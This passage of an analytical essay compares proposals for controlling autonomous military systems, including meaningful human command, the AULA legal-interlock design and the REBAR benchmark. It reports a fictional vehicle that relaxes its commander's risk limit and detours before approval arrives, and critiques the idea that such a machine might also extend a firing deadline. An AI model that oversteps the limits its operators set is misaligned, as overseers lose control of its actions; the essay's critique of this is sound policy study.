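*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's phrase but gives the machine more freedom. It starts from mission command, under which many Western armies tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. A machine would receive the commander's intent and some limits, and work out the rest itself.

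They contrast meaningful human command with direct supervision, in which a person oversees the system and can intervene at any time. Supervision requires a link that an enemy can jam, and it slows the machine to human speed. Under meaningful human command, the machine acts alone within limits that engineers have tested and certified. Accountability then depends more on the whole unit's orders, training and checks than on whether one person could have stopped the machine.

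Their example is a fictional evacuation. A soldier is unconscious and needs surgery, but anti-aircraft weapons make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander decides to use an uncrewed ground vehicle.

1. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly hidden one under trees, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow.
2. The commander chooses the route under the trees and puts concealment ahead of speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.
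3. The track is dusty, which makes the vehicle easier to spot. It slows down, adding 2 to 3 percent, and reports this.
4. A fallen tree blocks the track. The way round would add 7 percent, so the vehicle sends a message, but the message does not get through.
5. The vehicle relaxes the limit and takes the detour immediately. Partway through, the commander receives the message and approves.

Most commanders would probably be pleased with the vehicle, but the instruction "Notify me with a recommendation" does not specify whether the vehicle should wait for an answer, or for how long. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the vehicle exceeded the commander's risk threshold, and present this as the kind of initiative a good subordinate would show. If the 7 percent does not include the earlier delay, the total is 9 or 10 percent, about twice the limit.

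The vehicle was also allowed to do more after it lost its communications link. If it were armed, an enemy could jam the link to loosen the vehicle's limits, perhaps to provoke a strike on civilians.

A machine can act on such orders only if they are in a form it can process. Hepworth and colleagues suggest an ontology called Onto4MAT, which represents roles, effects, constraints, decisions and the reasons for them. In the evacuation, the roles would be commander and vehicle, the effect would be the soldier's arrival at surgery, and the constraints would include the 5 percent limit. The Naval Postgraduate School's Mission Execution Ontology has similar entries, but it is designed to check a fixed plan before launch, and this vehicle has to change its plan on the way.

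As with Sanders's firing rules, the planner would also need to label which constraints are absolute and which the vehicle may relax.

### Rules of engagement as executable clauses

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, gives the machine much less room for interpretation. It is mainly a design for commercial AI agents that make payments and contracts, but part of it covers defence.

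A registry first links each autonomous system to an identified legal person, which is the defence organisation for a military system. The rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan then become "smart legal instruments", which pair paragraphs of ordinary text with clauses a computer can test. A planner writes the mission plan in the normal format for orders and adds the clauses, and both take effect through the usual military approval.

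Software called a legal interlock tests each action before the system takes it, and returns one of four verdicts:

- **Allow:** the system may act.
- **Deny:** it may not.
- **Escalate:** a named person has to decide.
- **Forward:** a central system, called the control plane, has to decide because the interlock lacks the necessary information.

A machine-learning component can make the result stricter, but it cannot turn "deny" into "allow". So AULA would not let the evacuation vehicle relax its own limit.

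Blycha and colleagues illustrate the design with a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Four clauses run on a chip inside the drone and block forbidden manoeuvres whether or not the drone has a link. Two more run on the control plane, which tests the drone's records once contact returns. A planner has to choose where to put each rule carefully, because during link loss a rule on the chip can prevent a breach, while one on the control plane can only detect it afterwards. An order withdrawing the drone's authority also can't reach it until the link returns, although that authority still ends at the limits in the plan, such as its area or time.

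For some kinds of attack, a commander can require "allow" verdicts from several officers' interlocks, such as the commander's and a legal officer's. Each interlock contributes part of a cryptographic credential, and the weapon cannot attack until it has the number of parts the planner chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each officer independently has a 90 percent chance of answering in time and a 10 percent chance of approving a bad attack.

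| Approvals needed | Chance of enough answers in time | Chance of approving a bad attack, if everyone answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two officers | 81% | 1% |
| Any two of three officers | 97% | 3% |

These figures apply only if the officers themselves decide. But an interlock is software, and it could return "allow" by applying clauses that its officer approved days earlier, so two "allow" verdicts do not prove that two people looked at the target. A commander who wants both officers to look has to write clauses that escalate the decision to them.

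Without a link, distant officers cannot send their approvals, so the weapon cannot make this kind of attack. This default is cautious as long as nobody gets round it by collecting the approvals before launch.

Blycha and colleagues leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper, but they say that people must still judge whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate.

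### Civilians at 05:50

Suppose an armed ground vehicle is watching a bridge, with orders to destroy enemy supply trucks that cross before 06:00. The commander's staff believe the nearby village is empty. At 05:50, with the radio jammed, the vehicle's camera shows twenty villagers walking onto the bridge. Two minutes later, a supply truck follows them.

The table shows what each proposal would probably lead to if the vehicle recognises the villagers as civilians, which is a generous assumption.

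| Proposal | Someone foresaw civilians | Nobody did | At 06:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance control directive | The vehicle follows the instruction, presumably to hold fire | The result depends on how the directive treats unlisted situations | Authority ends if the directive includes the time |
| Meaningful human command | The vehicle holds fire or looks for a safer way to stop the truck | The vehicle decides from the commander's intent | The vehicle might extend its own deadline |
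| AULA | The interlock denies the shot | The interlock allows the shot, because the place, time and target all fit | Authority ends |

With an advance control directive, the commander and the experts in the simulation have to foresee the villagers. The vehicle compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and can take only the actions the directive authorises. If the directive permits attacks on supply trucks and doesn't mention bystanders, the vehicle may fire. If it permits attacks only on trucks crossing an otherwise empty bridge, the vehicle holds fire when villagers are on the bridge, even if nobody thought about them in advance. The narrower wording is safer because it doesn't require a list of everything that could go wrong.

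Meaningful human command has the best chance of handling a situation that nobody foresaw. If the commander has explained that the purpose is to slow the enemy's supplies without turning the local population against the army, a capable machine could infer that it should let the truck go. But a vehicle that relaxes a 5 percent limit for the sake of its mission might also relax a deadline by a minute. If the truck reached the bridge at 06:01, after the villagers had left, the vehicle might attack it, even though the commander might have chosen 06:00 because friendly engineers were due on the bridge.

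AULA would reliably enforce the deadline, but whether it protects the villagers depends on whoever drafted and reviewed the clauses. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that anything the clauses omit is "left unconstrained by them". They also propose narrowing a system's authority when it behaves unusually, but that would not help here, because the vehicle is behaving normally even though the bridge has changed. If a clause escalates doubtful cases, the interlock keeps the vehicle from firing until a person approves.

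The duty in Article 57 to cancel an attack applies even if nobody foresaw the villagers. A sensible design might combine two of the proposals. AULA's clauses would set fixed limits, and the machine would interpret the commander's intent only to be more cautious than the clauses require. The vehicle could then spare the villagers even if no clause required it to, but it could not fire at 06:01. The enemy might exploit this by sending each truck across behind a crowd, and the commander would have to accept that some trucks would get through.

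### Objections to deciding in advance

Devitt reports that medical directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but that extensive evidence shows they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly, and few families and doctors talk in enough detail to cover what eventually happens. War is at least as unpredictable, and Devitt says militaries should take this evidence seriously.

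She replies that autonomous systems are not people and can be limited. Planners may be able to specify acceptable behaviour for some of a system's functions, and the machine will not change its mind about the agreement. This argument works reasonably well for a robot in a sealed tunnel, where planners have little to miss. It is much weaker at the bridge, because restricting the vehicle's functions doesn't control who walks past it.

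A patient's directive also has a human reader, usually a doctor or relative who can ask what the patient would have wanted, while the vehicle has only its software. And a patient consents to their own treatment, whereas the villagers have not agreed to anything. To the related objection that commanders who sign a directive don't put themselves at risk, Devitt answers that they risk legal responsibility and "moral injury", the psychological harm of feeling responsible for something terrible. Those risks give the commander a good reason to be careful, but the villagers still have no say.

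Consent also requires accurate information. Devitt argues that a commander who was given only partial information to serve someone else's agenda could not be morally responsible for the result. If the staff called the village empty because they wanted the mission approved, much of the blame should therefore fall on them. Responsibility is harder to assign if they made an honest mistake.

Blycha and colleagues defend advance judgement by comparing it to a standing order to buy or sell shares at set prices. The resulting trade is fairly attributed to the person who chose the prices. But such an order depends almost entirely on price, while the lawfulness of a strike depends on what is happening around the target.

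They accept that clauses can omit something important, and propose several layers of protection, including software that checks an action against a written standard, referral to a person, and approval from other officers. They recognise that failures with a common cause would weaken this protection. The jammer at the bridge is such a cause, because it cuts off the commander and the other officers at the same time.

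Hepworth and colleagues respond to the question of responsibility raised by Sparrow and Matthias by arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. That chain includes whoever sent the vehicle to the bridge, but no one who decided to fire at a truck behind twenty villagers. In their evacuation story, the commander approved the detour while it was still under way and could have ordered the vehicle back, but a commander asked to approve a missile strike after it has hit the truck cannot change the result.

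### Testing the proposals

There is very little evidence that any of these proposals works. Devitt points to a war-gaming tool that can corrupt sensor readings and delay messages, which could help commanders see how a system behaves when its information is bad. She says the tool needs more development before anyone can verify it.

Hepworth and colleagues use their evacuation story to reassess whether machines can follow the principles of mission command. An earlier assessment answered "yes and no" for commander's intent, orders and initiative, and they change all three to "yes", with limits on initiative. A success in a story they wrote is weak support for the change. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet defined or measured how well a machine understands a shared mission.

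Blycha and colleagues are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without AULA, but have not yet reported results. The nearest evidence they cite is an Australian study by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who applied fixed rules about sources, refusals and referral to a person to four leading AI models. All four models gave better answers with the rules, across about 12,600 responses. But the models were advising on public-sector questions, and the study's recommendations exclude systems that act autonomously.

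The benchmarks planned under DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme could eventually help with testing, because they would rate both the ethical difficulty of a task and a system's readiness for it. DARPA published the call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, in January 2024. That December, it announced seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a two-phase, 24-month programme and compares its intended measure to technology readiness levels, a widely used scale from the 1970s for how mature a technology is.

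The policy behind such tests may also change. According to Blycha and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. They found no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had done so.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark, shows what a readiness score might look like. It breaks the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI into 135 things that a simulator can measure. The test system is a small drone that searches for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports it. The simulator can create thousands of versions of a mission with different weather, navigation problems and numbers of bystanders.

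The scoring needs careful reading. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the system's score for a group of tests is the difficulty of the easiest one it passed. A separate confidence figure gives the share of tests passed. In one of their examples, the difficulties are 30, 50 and 80:

| Result | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all three | 30 | 100% |
| Fails the easiest and passes the others | 50 | 67% |

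Failing a test raises the score. Diller and colleagues acknowledge this and report both figures, but a commander who saw only the score would choose the worse system.

REBAR also lets testers replace the drone's own object detection with perfect information from the simulator, which would be useful for the bridge scenario. If the drone fired on the truck in the normal test but held fire with perfect information, it had probably failed to recognise the villagers. If it fired both times, the fault was more likely in its rules or its reasoning.

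But someone still has to decide what to measure. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) objects that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". Random variation reduces this problem a little. If testers scatter bystanders across the map at random times, some will eventually reach the bridge just ahead of a truck, even if nobody planned it. The test will count the resulting shot as a failure only if the scoring includes harm to bystanders.
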